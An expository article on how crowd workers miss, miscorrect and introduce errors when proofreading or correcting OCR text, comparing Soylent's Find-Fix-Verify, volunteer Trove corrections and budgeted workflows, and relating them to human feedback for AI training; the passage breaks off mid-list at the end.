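# Crowd Worker Errors in Text Correction: Task Structure, Text Length and the Quality of Human Feedback for AI

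## Crowd correction, human feedback and how errors are counted

In crowd work, a requester splits a job into small tasks and posts them on an online platform, where people choose tasks and complete each one for a small fee. The platform researchers know best is Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Crowd workers label photographs, transcribe recordings, answer surveys and correct text. When they correct text, they miss some errors and introduce a few new ones. The number of errors in the result depends partly on the worker and partly on things the requester controls, such as how the job is divided and how much text each worker has to read.

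Correcting a text means finding and changing the places where it departs from some standard. The text may be a draft essay or the output of optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns scanned pages into text and makes some mistakes. *What impacts success in proofreading?* (Mouthaan and Vitello, 2022), a literature review for Cambridge University Press & Assessment, distinguishes a narrow sense of proofreading, which covers spelling, punctuation and grammar, from a broader one that also includes facts, sentence structure and logic. The broader job is harder for the reader, who can notice a contradiction only by remembering what came earlier.

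The simplest way to organise the work is single-pass proofing, in which one worker reads and corrects the whole text. Trove, the National Library of Australia's archive of digitised newspapers, works roughly like this, though with volunteers. According to its help page, *Text Correction*, a reader opens an article, edits the computer's transcript to match the scanned image beside it, and saves. The change reaches the search index within about five minutes. Later visitors can correct a bad edit, but nobody is required to check. Other methods divide the work. In Find-Fix-Verify, the best known of them, some workers mark problems, others correct them, and a third group votes on the corrections.

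### Human feedback and the people who give it

People who are paid to read text and report what is wrong with it now help build AI models. Developers collect this feedback because nobody can define a good answer in a form a computer can optimise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, treats people's recorded preferences as a substitute for that definition.

In the usual procedure, a model that already writes fluently produces two answers to the same request, and an annotator (anyone who labels, rates or corrects data) picks the better one. That choice is called a preference label. The developer then trains a separate model, the reward model, on many of these labels to predict which of two answers people would pick. The reward model can also score a single answer. Finally, the developer adjusts the original model so that high-scoring answers become more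 probable and low-scoring ones less so. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the comparisons look simple but that good ones are slow and expensive to gather at scale, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) calls collecting them a critical bottleneck. Annotators also rate single answers and criticise them in writing. They rewrite bad answers too, which is a form of text correction.

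The kind of people who work as annotators has changed. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "their new job is teaching AI to replace them", ChatGPT owed much of its fluency to thousands of workers at companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI, who wrote replies a helpful assistant might give and scored the model's best attempts. The industry then began to worry that chatbots trained on such scores sounded clever but were still too unreliable to be of much use. Programming was an exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. No such check exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies started paying professionals to create one by writing long lists of criteria for good work.

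The feature follows Katya (a pseudonym), a former journalist who had moved into content marketing and lost that work to AI. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data, put her on a project where several hundred people wrote questions a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and the criteria that made the answer ideal. One task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. Mercor cancelled the project within days. Her next assignment was closer to the older kind of rating. She scored real users' conversations with a chatbot on its tone and on how well it followed instructions. She started on a Sunday evening and worked until she had to sleep.

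Mercor says about 30,000 professionals are on its platform each week. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes the same trade, in which start-ups pay white-collar workers to teach AI models their jobs. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) finds that these workers include laid-off corporate staff, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a side job and recent graduates with advanced degrees. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor wants an office in Asia to win clients there, including Chinese model developers.

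Cheaper data work continues alongside expert work. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union report on data workers in the United States, lists low wages, time pressure, inadequate training and unclear evaluation metrics among the workers' complaints. A union has an interest in such findings, but anyone would expect readers to miss things when they are short of time and their instructions are vague.

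AI systems also supply a growing share of the feedback. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model makes the comparisons an annotator would otherwise make, and Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against a list of principles. People still write the principles and the criteria, and a mistake in them affects every answer a model grades with them.

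### Misses, wrong corrections and introduced errors

*Overview of the 2017 ALTA Shared Task* (Mollá and Cassidy, 2017) reproduces an article from the *Broadford Courier* of 2 February 1917 as a sample of Trove's holdings. In a joke in the article, a visitor asks whether the lady of the house can be seen, and the Irish servant replies, in the OCR transcript, "She's six feet hoigh, and four feet Sotde!" The newspaper presumably printed "woide", to match "hoigh". A corrector could therefore go wrong by leaving "Sotde" as it is, changing it to "wide", or changing "hoigh" to "high".

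A corrector who leaves the error "Sotde" unchanged has made a miss. Changing it to "wide" would be a wrong correction, because that is not what the paper printed either. Changing "hoigh" to "high" would be an introduced error, because the transcript already matched the paper. What counts as an error depends on the standard. Trove asks volunteers to match the printed page, so "high" is a mistake there, but a copy-editor preparing the joke for modern readers might want it.

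To sort errors into these types, a researcher needs to compare the text the worker received, the text the worker returned and a trusted version, word by word. If a received word was wrong and the worker left it unchanged, the worker missed the error. If the worker changed a wrong word but the result still differs from the trusted version, it is a wrong correction. If the worker changed a correct word to a wrong one, it is an introduced error. With only the returned text and the trusted version, the researcher can count the remaining errors but cannot tell which type each one is.

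Three scores summarise the result:

- Detection rate = errors the worker marked or changed ÷ errors present
- Fix accuracy = correct fixes ÷ errors the worker marked or changed
- Net improvement = (errors before − errors after) ÷ errors before

Suppose a text contains 50 errors. A worker marks 35 of them, fixes 30 correctly and 5 wrongly, and introduces 4 new errors elsewhere. Detection is 35/50, or 70%. Fix accuracy is 30/35, or 86%. The returned text contains the 15 errors the worker missed, the 5 wrong corrections and the 4 new errors, for a total of 24. Net improvement is (50 − 24)/50, or 52%. A requester who looked only at detection and fix accuracy would overestimate how much the worker improved the text.

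Misses and wrong corrections don't affect net improvement, since each was one error before and is still one error after. Net improvement is therefore correct fixes minus introduced errors, divided by the original number of errors, which in this example is (30 − 4)/50. The table compares the example with two other invented cases.

| | The example | A heavier hand | A nearly clean text |
|---|---|---|---|
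| Errors before | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Marked or changed | 35 | 42 | 4 |
| Fixed correctly | 30 | 31 | 3 |
| Fixed wrongly | 5 | 11 | 1 |
| Missed | 15 | 8 | 1 |
| Introduced | 4 | 14 | 4 |
| Errors after | 24 | 33 | 6 |
| Detection rate | 70% | 84% | 80% |
| Fix accuracy | 86% | 74% | 75% |
| Net improvement | 52% | 34% | −20% |

The heavy-handed worker finds more of the errors but returns a worse text. In the nearly clean text, even a worker with a respectable detection rate leaves more errors than it started with. Workers have more chances to introduce errors when they handle more correct text, but they can only fix as many errors as the text contains. This matters for AI feedback because a strong model's answer may have only one or two flaws in a thousand words.

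Net improvement also treats all remaining errors as equal, even though some are harder to notice. A later reader can see that "Sotde" is wrong but has no reason to check the mistaken "Wide" against the scan, because it is a real word.

Measured accuracy also depends on whether errors are counted by character or by word. Studies of OCR often use the character error rate, which adds up the substituted, deleted and inserted characters and divides by the length of the true text. The proportional fall in that rate is another way to measure net improvement. *CLOCR-C* (Bourne, 2025) used language models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation to correct nineteenth-century British periodicals, and the best of them cut the character error rate by more than 60%. Accuracy is lower when counted by word. If 90% of characters are right and errors fall independently, a five-letter word is entirely right with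 probability 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%. *Crowdsourcing the world’s cultural heritage* (Zarndt, Geiger and colleagues, 2013) uses this conversion for old Californian newspapers, where a character accuracy of 92.6% becomes a word accuracy of 68%. The conversion probably underestimates word accuracy, because OCR errors tend to cluster in smudged or torn patches and so affect fewer words than the same number of scattered errors would.

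### Some errors are easier to see than others

A detection rate depends on the kinds of errors in a text as well as on the people looking for them. In two eye-tracking experiments on proofreading, readers detected wrong words (real words in the wrong place) less often than misspellings, and errors in function words, such as "of" and "the", less often than errors in words that carry more of the content. The experiments set out to test whether people overlook more mistakes in their own writing than in other people's. The first found no such effect and the second found only a weak, non-significant one, so the kind of error made a clearer difference than who had written the text.

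Older experiments support this. Mouthaan and Vitello describe a 1991 experiment in which Daneman and Stainton gave undergraduates a 1,100-word text with planted errors. The students were worse at catching a wrong word when it sounded like the right one, such as "bored" for "board", even when they had first read a clean copy of the text. In 1983 Monk and Hulme found that readers overlook a misspelling more easily when it keeps the outline of the word, with tall letters in the same places. Mouthaan and Vitello found only three such proofreading studies on properties of words, none of them recent, but the results are consistent.

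The most useful numbers come from *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?* (Huang and Staub, 2021). It reviews experiments, several of them by Huang and Staub, in which people read sentences one at a time and then answered whether anything was wrong with each one. In one experiment, 36 test sentences were mixed with 72 ordinary ones that had comprehension questions instead, so the task would not feel like proofreading. Readers noticed a repeated noun ("the swing swing") about 90% of the time and two adjacent words in the wrong order about 86% of the time. They noticed a missing "the" 67% of the time and a repeated "the" only 46% of the time.

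An experimenter who planted 50 repeated nouns would therefore report a detection rate near 90%, while one who planted 50 repeated instances of "the" would report less than half. An even mixture would give 68%. Detection rates from different experiments are comparable only if they used similar kinds of errors.

OCR mistakes are often non-words like "Sotde", which are among the easier errors to spot. Current AI models hardly ever misspell words, and their errors are more likely to be false statements in fluent sentences. That suggests people will detect a smaller share of the errors in AI output than in scanned newspapers, but this is an inference from proofreading, not a measurement of AI labelling.

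### What a volunteer crowd did to Australian newspapers

GLAM Workbench (a set of tools for analysing library data) counts 15.9 million newspaper articles with at least one correction, or 6.38% of the total, in *Corrections of OCRd text in Trove's newspapers*. Two groups of researchers wanted to use the corrected articles as reference text for automatic OCR correction, but both had difficulty.

The researchers Evershed and Fitch assembled one such dataset and then judged it too unreliable to measure a correction system against. Bourne reports that they found volunteers had left some lines uncorrected, moved line boundaries, added content and changed words. The uncorrected lines contain misses, and the added content is clearly introduced error. The changed words are harder to classify because each may be a wrong correction of an OCR mistake or an alteration of something that was right, and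 Bourne gives neither a breakdown nor any counts. Some are very likely wrong corrections, if only because, under Trove's guidelines, volunteers who cannot make out the print should leave the text alone or use their "best guess". The guidelines also let volunteers repair small printing slips such as transposed letters, so some of the changed words may be improvements that depart from the page. Evershed and Fitch solved the problem by producing careful new transcriptions, including one that covers 159 of the Trove articles.

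Mollá and Cassidy built a second dataset for a student competition. They took 7,941 articles that nobody had corrected by 2015 but somebody had corrected by July 2017, and used the later version as the target. Correctors had left some OCR errors in these articles too, so a program that fixed one of those errors would have lost marks.

The results from California look much better. Zarndt and colleagues checked lines that volunteers had corrected in the California Digital Newspaper Collection. Character accuracy rose from about 70–93% to about 98–100%, depending on the newspaper. The least accurate corrector in the sample still raised accuracy from 86.5% to 98.3%, which cut the errors from 13.5 to 1.7 per hundred characters, a net improvement of 87%.

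The two findings are more compatible than they seem. The Californian sample was small and came from the most prolific correctors, one of whom had done about a third of the 1.27 million corrected lines. The researchers acknowledge that such people may also be the most careful. A sample of corrected lines would also tend to miss the lines volunteers skipped, which were among the main defects in the Australian data. Dedicated correctors seem to do very good work on the lines they choose. The volunteers in both countries were unpaid, and a crowd worker on a fixed fee has less reason to spend time on text that is hard to read.

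### Agreement is not accuracy

A trusted version of the text is expensive to produce, and many labelling jobs, such as judging which of two essays on grief is better, have no answer key. Requesters therefore often use inter-annotator agreement instead, which is how often annotators give the same item the same label.

Raw agreement means little when most items need no action. In Mollá and Cassidy's competition, a program that returned the OCR text unchanged would have scored 84.6% on the chosen measure if the organisers had not excluded material already in the original. A kappa score corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance: kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

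Kappa still does not measure accuracy. Suppose a text of 1,000 words has 50 wrong words, and two workers each mark 35 of them and nothing else. If both mark the same 35, their kappa is 1, but they both miss the other 15 errors. If they overlap on only 25, and each marks another 10 errors that the other missed, they agree on 980 of the 1,000 words. Chance agreement would be about 932 words, so their kappa is roughly 0.70. Each worker in both pairs finds 70% of the errors, but the pair with the lower kappa is more useful because together they find 45 errors instead of 35.

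Two readers may well miss the same error because they read in much the same way. Huang and Staub favour the explanation that readers infer what the writer meant and take in the corrected sentence, sometimes without noticing the error. When readers in their study missed a repeated "the", their eyes moved just as they did over a correct sentence. Detection rose only to 66% when readers looked directly at both copies of the word.

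Adding readers does not necessarily help either, because a majority vote improves detection of easy errors but slightly reduces detection of hard ones. If three people independently read a sentence with a repeated "the", and each has a 46% chance of noticing it, a majority will notice it 44% of the time. For a repeated noun, the same vote raises detection from 90% to 97%. If the requester instead accepts any problem that at least one of the three has marked, detection of the repeated "the" rises to 84%, but every false alarm is accepted too. These figures assume that the readers miss errors independently. Some sentences are harder for everybody, so real groups will probably do somewhat worse at catching what a single reader misses.

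Disagreement between preference labels is also ambiguous. Two annotators may choose different answers because one missed a false claim, or because one prefers brevity and the other prefers detail. The label records only the choice, so a developer who discards every disputed comparison will remove differences of taste along with mistakes. The developer will also keep comparisons in which both annotators missed the same false claim.

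## How Find-Fix-Verify works, stage by stage

*Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) introduced Find-Fix-Verify as part of a Microsoft Word add-in of the same name. A writer selects text and presses a button, and the add-in posts small paid tasks on Mechanical Turk. Workers proofread the text, shorten it or carry out an instruction the writer has typed. Proofreading and shortening both use Find-Fix-Verify, which the add-in runs separately on each paragraph.

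In the Find stage, up to ten workers read the paragraph. Each marks at least one phrase or sentence that needs editing but doesn't edit the text. When at least 20% of the workers (two out of ten) mark the same area, Soylent keeps it as a "patch" for the next stage.

In the Fix stage, three to five workers see the paragraph with one patch highlighted, and each writes a revision. They can read the whole paragraph but can edit only the sentences that contain the patch. Soylent sends out all the patches at once, so different people usually work on different patches.

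In the Verify stage, three to five new workers see the revisions in random order and vote. Nobody who wrote a revision for a paragraph may vote on that paragraph. For proofreading, workers pick the best revision, and the writer sees it as the default in a menu of alternatives. For shortening, they flag bad revisions instead, and Soylent removes any that a majority flags. The writer sets the paragraph's length with a slider, so Soylent needs as many usable revisions as possible.

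A stage can stall if few workers accept the task. After 15 minutes (20 in the published tests), Soylent moves on if at least six finders, three fixers or three voters have finished, depending on the stage. With only six finders, a patch still needs two marks, because one in six is below the 20% threshold. An error is therefore less likely to reach the Fix stage when there are fewer finders.

### Why the work is divided

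Bernstein and colleagues had worked with 8,809 workers on 2,256 tasks by the time they published. Their rule of thumb was that about 30% of the results from open-ended tasks, which have many acceptable answers, are poor. They blamed two kinds of worker in particular.

The "Lazy Turker" does as little as possible to get paid. Asked to proofread an error-filled school essay on *Of Mice and Men*, one such worker added a single letter to correct the spelling of "comradeship" and changed nothing else. The researchers point out in a 2015 version of the paper, published with a preface by Kittur (2015), that this was probably the only word the worker's browser had underlined.

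The "Eager Beaver" does too much. Asked to reword a phrase in the same essay, one worker replaced "dominant" with a string of ten near-synonyms, which made the sentence ungrammatical. Others left comments in the document or reformatted paragraphs. Workers trying to help also introduced errors, such as shortening the novel's title to *Of Mice* and calling the novel a film.

Soylent separates Find from Fix to counter lazy workers. A lazy worker who can choose which error to correct will pick the easiest one, and if everyone does this, the hard errors stay in the text. Workers in the Fix stage are given a particular patch to revise, so they can't make that choice. The separation also lets Soylent identify which revisions address the same problem, which would be hard to do from five freely edited paragraphs. An overeager worker can do only limited damage in the Fix stage because the rest of the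 paragraph is locked.

The Verify stage is meant to remove bad revisions. The rationale is that people are better at judging suggestions than writing them, an observation Bernstein and colleagues describe as anecdotal. A common alternative is to mix in questions with known answers and drop the workers who fail them. Bernstein and colleagues note in the 2015 version that this suits voting better than rewriting, because a sentence can have many good revisions and a worker's answer may match none of the stored ones.

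### The proofreading test

To test the proofreading feature, Bernstein and colleagues collected five texts that needed work and labelled every spelling, grammar and style error themselves, finding 49 in total. They then ran Soylent on each text, paying $0.06 for a Find task, $0.08 for a Fix and $0.04 for a Verify.

| Text | Words | Errors | Caught | Fixed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad prose that Word's checker passes | 49 | 9 | 9 | 8 | $4.76 |
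| Essay by a learner of English | 166 | 12 | 5 | 4 | $2.26 |
| Notes from a talk | 107 | 14 | 8 | 8 | $4.72 |
| Wikipedia article | 63 | 8 | 7 | 6 | $2.18 |
| Draft of a research paper | 135 | 6 | 4 | 3 | $3.30 |
| Total | 520 | 49 | 33 | 29 | $17.22 |

The crowd caught 33 of the 49 errors (67%). It fixed 29 of those 33 (88%), or 59% of all the errors. Each fixed error cost about 59 cents. The median work time was 2.8 minutes, but waiting for people to accept the tasks added about 18 minutes.

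The 59% is a ceiling on net improvement, because Bernstein and colleagues didn't count the errors that workers introduced into the final texts.

Word's own grammar checker found 15 of the errors. Together, Word and the crowd flagged 40, or 82%, so they had only eight in common. The paper's conclusion describes this as "finding and correcting" 82% of the errors, but 82% is the share flagged. The test still makes a good case for using both, since Word had missed most of the errors the crowd found.

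Workers caught 94% of the errors in the two shortest texts (16 of 17) and 53% in the other three (17 of 32). Length may not explain the difference, because workers caught only 57% of the errors in the notes, which were split into two paragraphs of about 50 words each. With five texts of five different kinds, the test can't separate the effect of length from that of the type of writing or the type of error.

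### Why errors survived

Sixteen errors never made it into a patch, and seven of them were in the essay by the learner of English. That essay cost $2.26, which at the published prices pays for the finders and three to five patches, depending on how many workers took each task. The essay had twelve errors in eight sentences, so most of them probably never got a second mark.

The other four errors were in patches, but nobody fixed them. Each shared a patch with at least one other error, and the fixers corrected only the most noticeable problem. Bernstein and colleagues call this the feature's most common fault. Their scoring partly hides it, because they counted an error as caught if it lay anywhere inside a patch. If two finders mark a sentence for a glaring mistake, every other mistake in that sentence counts as caught, even if nobody noticed it.

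No step in the method would catch such an error. The fixers know that the highlighted text contains an error but not how many, and once they have repaired the obvious one, the job looks finished. The voters then compare the revisions with each other, so if none of them repairs the minor error, whichever one they choose still contains it.

Workers missed some errors because they didn't know the subject. The learner's essay had "GUI" where the writer meant "GUIs", and workers who had never heard of a graphical user interface couldn't tell that the plural was missing. One change to the research draft was a matter of taste. Its author liked to use three hyphens as a dash, and a worker replaced one of these dashes with a semicolon.

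### What the voting stage added

In the proofreading test, the fixers made 62 different suggestions, of which 28 (45%) were ungrammatical, well above the 30% rule of thumb. Even so, 29 of the 33 caught errors got a correct replacement, which Bernstein and colleagues take as a sign that workers are much better at verifying than at writing.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the 45% error rate counts each distinct suggestion once, however many workers made it. If four fixers write "is" and one writes "be", half of the distinct suggestions are wrong, although only a fifth of the workers made a mistake. Correct fixes tend to match each other more than wrong ones do, so the typical fixer was probably wrong less than 45% of the time, and the voters had an easier job than a 45% error rate would have given them.

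The shortening test gives a more direct measure of Verify, and a less flattering one. Workers made 126 suggestions for shortening five texts, and 37 of them were ungrammatical. The voters removed 19 of the 37 and let 18 through. They also removed 15 grammatical ones. (When they compute an error rate for the stage, the researchers divide the 33 wrong decisions by 137 suggestions rather than 126, yet report 26.1%. Dividing by 126 gives 26.2% and dividing by 137 gives 24.1%, so 126 is almost certainly the right total.)

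Voting therefore cut the share of ungrammatical suggestions from 29% (37 of 126) to 20% (18 of 92), but it also removed 17% of the grammatical ones (15 of 89). The voters were wrong about 26% of the suggestions, while accepting every suggestion would have been wrong 29% of the time. Word's grammar checker caught 13 of the 37 ungrammatical suggestions, and Word and the voters together caught 24.

The voters deserve some leniency for two reasons. They were also looking for revisions that changed the meaning, but the researchers scored only grammar, so some of the 15 may have deserved removal. The instructions also required every voter to flag at least one revision for its style or grammar and at least one for changing the meaning, even if all of them were fine. Voting may have done better in proofreading because voters only had to pick the best option, which works as long as the list includes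 a good revision and most people recognise it.

### The probabilities behind the stages

Some simple arithmetic shows what the worker numbers can achieve. Suppose each finder has the same chance p of marking a given error, independently of the others. With n finders and two marks needed, the error survives to the Fix stage with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The two subtracted terms are the chance that nobody marks the error and the chance that exactly one person does.

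| Chance that each finder marks the error | Survives with ten finders | Survives with six finders |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 11% |
| 20% | 62% | 34% |
| 30% | 85% | 58% |
| 50% | 99% | 89% |

The low threshold keeps many errors that a majority vote would discard. Ten finders are more likely than one reader to catch an error unless each person's chance of noticing it is below about 2.5%. The right-hand column shows that an error each finder marks 20% of the time would probably be caught without a timeout but can become likely to be missed with one.

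The Fix stage needs only one good revision. If three fixers are each wrong 45% of the time, all three will be wrong 9% of the time (0.45³), so at least one revision will be good 91% of the time. With five fixers, this rises to 98%. With ten finders and three fixers, an error that each finder marks 30% of the time would therefore reach the voters with a good revision about 77% of the time.

These figures are too optimistic where workers fail for the same reason. In the proofreading test, 12% of the caught errors went unfixed, close to the predicted 9%. The calculation treats failures as random, but all four of these involved a smaller error beside a bigger one, and more fixers would mostly have repaired the bigger one again. Similarly, more workers wouldn't have helped with the missing plural on "GUIs" if none of them knew the term.

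How likely finders are to mark an error also depends on what else is in the paragraph. Finders have to mark at least one problem, and a lazy finder will mark exactly one. If a paragraph has twelve equally obvious errors and each of ten finders marks one at random, each error has only a 20% chance of getting at least two marks. On average, Soylent would pass on between two and three of the twelve, even though every finder could have pointed out all of them. Bernstein and colleagues also warn that lazy workers may prefer errors near the start of a paragraph, which would leave the end of a long one poorly covered.

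Independence is even harder to arrange when a language model does the work. In *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues (2023) surveyed 107 papers and rebuilt three crowd methods, including Soylent's text shortening, as sequences of model calls. They conclude that the random variation in a model's answers is different from the diversity of a crowd, so a designer has to create variety on purpose. They also found limits to how well models check their own work.

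### Choosing the number of workers on a budget

Soylent's numbers (ten finders, a 20% threshold, five fixers per patch) were practical guesses. The number of tasks grows quickly from one stage to the next. If ten finders produce five patches, the Fix stage needs 25 fixers. If all 25 revisions differ and each gets five votes, the Verify stage takes 125 tasks.

*BudgetFix* (Tran-Thanh, Huynh and colleagues, 2014) starts from a spending limit for each sentence and calculates how many people to hire at each stage. It sends Fixers only the locations whose share of the marks is within a set margin of the top location's share. Fixers may answer that nothing needs fixing. After each round, the algorithm drops the location with the least support, until one is left. It then chooses between the revisions of that location in the same way. It spends most of the money on choosing between options with similar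 support.

The BudgetFix experiment compared Soylent's settings with 163 versions of BudgetFix on 97 sentences, each with one planted error, either an extra letter, a missing letter or a grammar mistake. Soylent's settings corrected 86 sentences (89%) at an average of $1.40 each. The accuracy of 124 BudgetFix versions was statistically indistinguishable from Soylent's. The other 39 were clearly less accurate, mostly because they used only two to four finders or fixers. The 124 versions cost 32% less than Soylent on average, but this slightly overstates the saving because some of them corrected up to seven fewer sentences. Those that corrected exactly as many as Soylent cost 16% less.

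The 89% in this experiment is far above the 59% in the original proofreading test, although the worker numbers were the same. Workers had only one sentence to check, and it contained no bigger error to distract them from the planted one. The errors were also simpler, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of any one of these differences.

Tran-Thanh and colleagues also prove that the chance of a wrong result falls exponentially as the budget grows. They assume that finders mark the true error more often than any other location, and that fixers and voters are each right more than half the time. If most people share a mistaken belief about a sentence, hiring more of them makes a wrong result more likely.

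The guarantee is also of little use at realistic budgets. For the Find stage, the proof limits the chance of losing the true error to at most 2 × exp(−Nε²/2), where N is the number of finders and ε is the margin. One of the main configurations in the experiment had ten finders and a margin of 0.1, which gives a limit of 1.9. This is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. A requester would need 738 finders for one sentence to lower the limit to 5% at that margin. The support for the method therefore comes from the experiment, where this configuration matched Soylent's accuracy for $1.08 a sentence.

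A year later, the same group (Tran-Thanh, Huynh and colleagues) dealt with whole collections of sentences in *Crowdsourcing Complex Workflows under Budget Constraints* (2015). Their algorithm, Budgeteer, first sends every sentence to three finders. If all three mark the same place, three fixers revise it, and if the fixers also agree, the sentence needs little further work. Budgeteer spends the money saved on sentences where people disagreed. On 100 sentences, it reached 85% accuracy at $0.75 per sentence, while Soylent's settings reached 84% at $1.38. BudgetFix did as well as Budgeteer when its settings were right, but fell to 73% after small changes to two of them.

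Disagreement among workers was a useful guide to a sentence's difficulty. Workers agreed in the first round on 39% of the easiest sentences, but also on 28% of the hardest, which came from the terms and conditions of shopping websites. Allocating money by readability scores alone would have meant overspending on some of those. Extra spending brought smaller and smaller gains in accuracy, and could never have raised it to 100%, because there were several sentences that no worker corrected.

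### Corrections that depend on each other

Find-Fix-Verify treats each patch as a separate problem, which in the shortening test led to mistakes that no individual worker could have foreseen. One technical sentence described two parts of a key, each with its name in brackets. One worker shortened the first description by cutting the name, and another shortened the second by cutting everything but the name. Each cut was reasonable on its own, but together they left two descriptions that didn't match. Fixers could also vote to delete a patch but couldn't adjust the words around the gap, so deletions left stray capitals and punctuation.

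Quality can suffer when a change affects a large area or several related areas, which Kittur identifies as an important limitation. *Soylent* gives an example in its plans for future work. A writer who renames Michael as Michelle needs to change every "he" that refers to the character to "she", and those words may be pages apart. Feldman and McInnis (2020) reviewed 24 crowd-writing systems in *How We Write with Crowds* and found that designers struggle to fit separate contributions into paragraphs and keep the whole coherent. According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the problems that dividing the work creates include incoherence and errors that carry over from one stage to the next.

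In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) criticize crowdsourcing workflows more broadly for constraining complex work. Bernstein was one of the method's inventors and the lead author of *Soylent*. The 2015 version of *Soylent* had already acknowledged that the method hinders skilled workers, who may see that a paragraph needs rewriting but are allowed to change only one sentence.

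One reply is to make the order of the stages flexible. *A Programming Language With a POMDP Inside* (2016) expresses Find-Fix-Verify as a decision process, in which a program estimates how good the current text is from incomplete evidence, then chooses whether to pay for another round of finding and fixing, ask for votes on which version is better, or stop. A second round could catch a minor error that a bigger one hid in the first round. BudgetFix never goes back to an earlier stage, and Tran-Thanh and colleagues suggest that letting it do so would make it more efficient.

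This doesn't help a skilled worker who wants to restructure a paragraph, since each step is still a small edit. That may not matter much for ordinary proofreading, because workers can usually correct a misspelled word or a wrong verb ending without changing the next sentence. The criticism therefore applies mainly to contradictions, changes of tense and other errors that run through a text.

### The missing comparison with single readers

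Bernstein and colleagues compared the crowd's proofreading with Word's grammar checker, and the chosen corrections with the raw suggestions. They didn't give the same five texts to workers who each corrected a whole text alone. The test therefore shows that Find-Fix-Verify can catch two-thirds of the errors in bad prose and fix most of those, but not how much of that is due to dividing the work. Their claim that combining Find and Fix gives poor coverage is a plausible inference from how lazy workers behave, but they give no figures for it. The two budget studies don't measure the effect of dividing the work either, because they compare only versions of Find-Fix-Verify.

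The omission matters more because an average text in the proofreading test took 57 paid tasks and cost $3.44. For that money, a requester could have hired several people to each correct the whole text, then kept the best version or combined their corrections. A fair test would give single readers the same texts for the same total pay, and count the errors they introduced as well as the ones they fixed.

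## Single-pass and two-phase correction compared at different text lengths

The closest study to that fair test used scanned documents instead of draft prose. In *Toward the optimized crowdsourcing strategy for OCR post-correction*, Suissa, Elmalech and Zhitomirsky-Geffet (2020) asked 753 Mechanical Turk workers to correct OCR errors in historical text. The tasks used either single-pass proofing or two-phase correction, which keeps the Find and Fix stages of Find-Fix-Verify but omits the Verify vote. The researchers also varied text length and whether workers saw a scanned image of the page beside the text.

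### How the OCR experiment worked

Suissa's thesis, *Optimizing OCR Error Correction of Historical Newspapers in Hebrew using Neural Networks*, reports 3,796 corrected texts, or about five per worker. The Hebrew version of the thesis abstract, *אופטימיזציית תיקון שגיאות OCR של עיתונות היסטורית בעברית באמצעות רשתות נוירונים*, defines short texts as single sentences, medium texts as paragraphs and long texts as whole articles. Three lengths and two task structures, each with or without the image, make twelve possible combinations. If the researchers used all twelve equally, each covered about 316 texts.

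Every item had a correct text, a copy with common OCR errors and a "scanned image" that Suissa produced artificially. The researchers therefore had an exact answer key, which the Trove datasets lacked. The work may have been easier than real correction, because an artificial image might not have the smudges and faded ink that make OCR software fail.

Suissa describes the divided method as two sub-tasks, finding errors and fixing them, and mentions no Verify stage. The experiment therefore can't show whether the full three-stage method beats a single reader. The Verify stage, in which workers vote on the fixes, may matter less for OCR than it did for Soylent, where nearly half of the fixers' distinct proofreading suggestions were ungrammatical. Unlike a sentence of prose, which can be revised in many ways, a scanned word has only one right answer, and a fixer who has the image can check it.

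The researchers scored the results for quality, time efficiency and effectiveness, which balances the other two. None of these scores measures attention, so if workers leave more errors in long texts, lapsed attention is only a possible explanation.

### The best arrangement depends on the goal

The table shows which arrangement did better on each measure. Its last column covers text that the requester can't divide. This can happen with digitised newspapers when the software makes mistakes in segmentation, the step that identifies where each article and paragraph begins and ends. The requester may then have long stretches of text with no reliable place to cut them.

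| Goal | If the text can be split | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Paragraphs, two-phase, with the image | Whole articles, single-pass |
| Time efficiency | Whole articles, single-pass, no image | The same |
| Effectiveness | Single sentences, two-phase | No simple rule |

These rankings come from the abstracts of the 2020 paper and the thesis. Both abstracts report the winners for quality on divisible text and for time efficiency, but only the thesis abstract reports the rest. Neither gives scores for the separate conditions, so the winning margins could be large or small. Both also omit text lengths in words, rates of pay, and separate counts of misses and wrong corrections.

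Two-phase correction won on paragraphs but lost on whole articles, and Suissa calls the whole-article result surprising. That result is the most informative one because it shows that the benefit of separating Find from Fix depends on how much text each worker has to handle. Lapses of attention are one possible explanation. Another is that a single-pass reader who has seen a name spelled correctly in the second paragraph can use it to repair the same name in the ninth, while a fixer who goes straight from one marked word to the next may never see the correct spelling. Nobody has tested this second explanation against the experiment's data, and it would matter less when the worker has the image.

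Context may also explain why paragraphs gave better quality than single sentences. Many OCR errors turn one real word into another, and a worker who sees only one sentence has less context to work from. The image helps with the same problem. Without it, a worker who sees "Sotde" in the *Broadford Courier* joke can only guess, and will probably guess "wide".

The most time-efficient setup is less surprising, since one person reads the text once, without comparing it with an image or opening a new task after every paragraph. A requester who wants to make a large archive somewhat more searchable might reasonably choose it. Working without the image is also sometimes the only option. In *Survey of Post-OCR Processing Approaches*, Nguyen, Jatowt and colleagues (2021) note that the original documents are often unavailable, for copyright and other reasons.

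Single sentences won on effectiveness although paragraphs gave better quality, so the sentences must have been quicker to correct. Some invented numbers show how each length can win on a different measure. Suppose that, for every 1,000 words:

- whole articles in a single pass take 10 minutes of work and lose 30% of their errors
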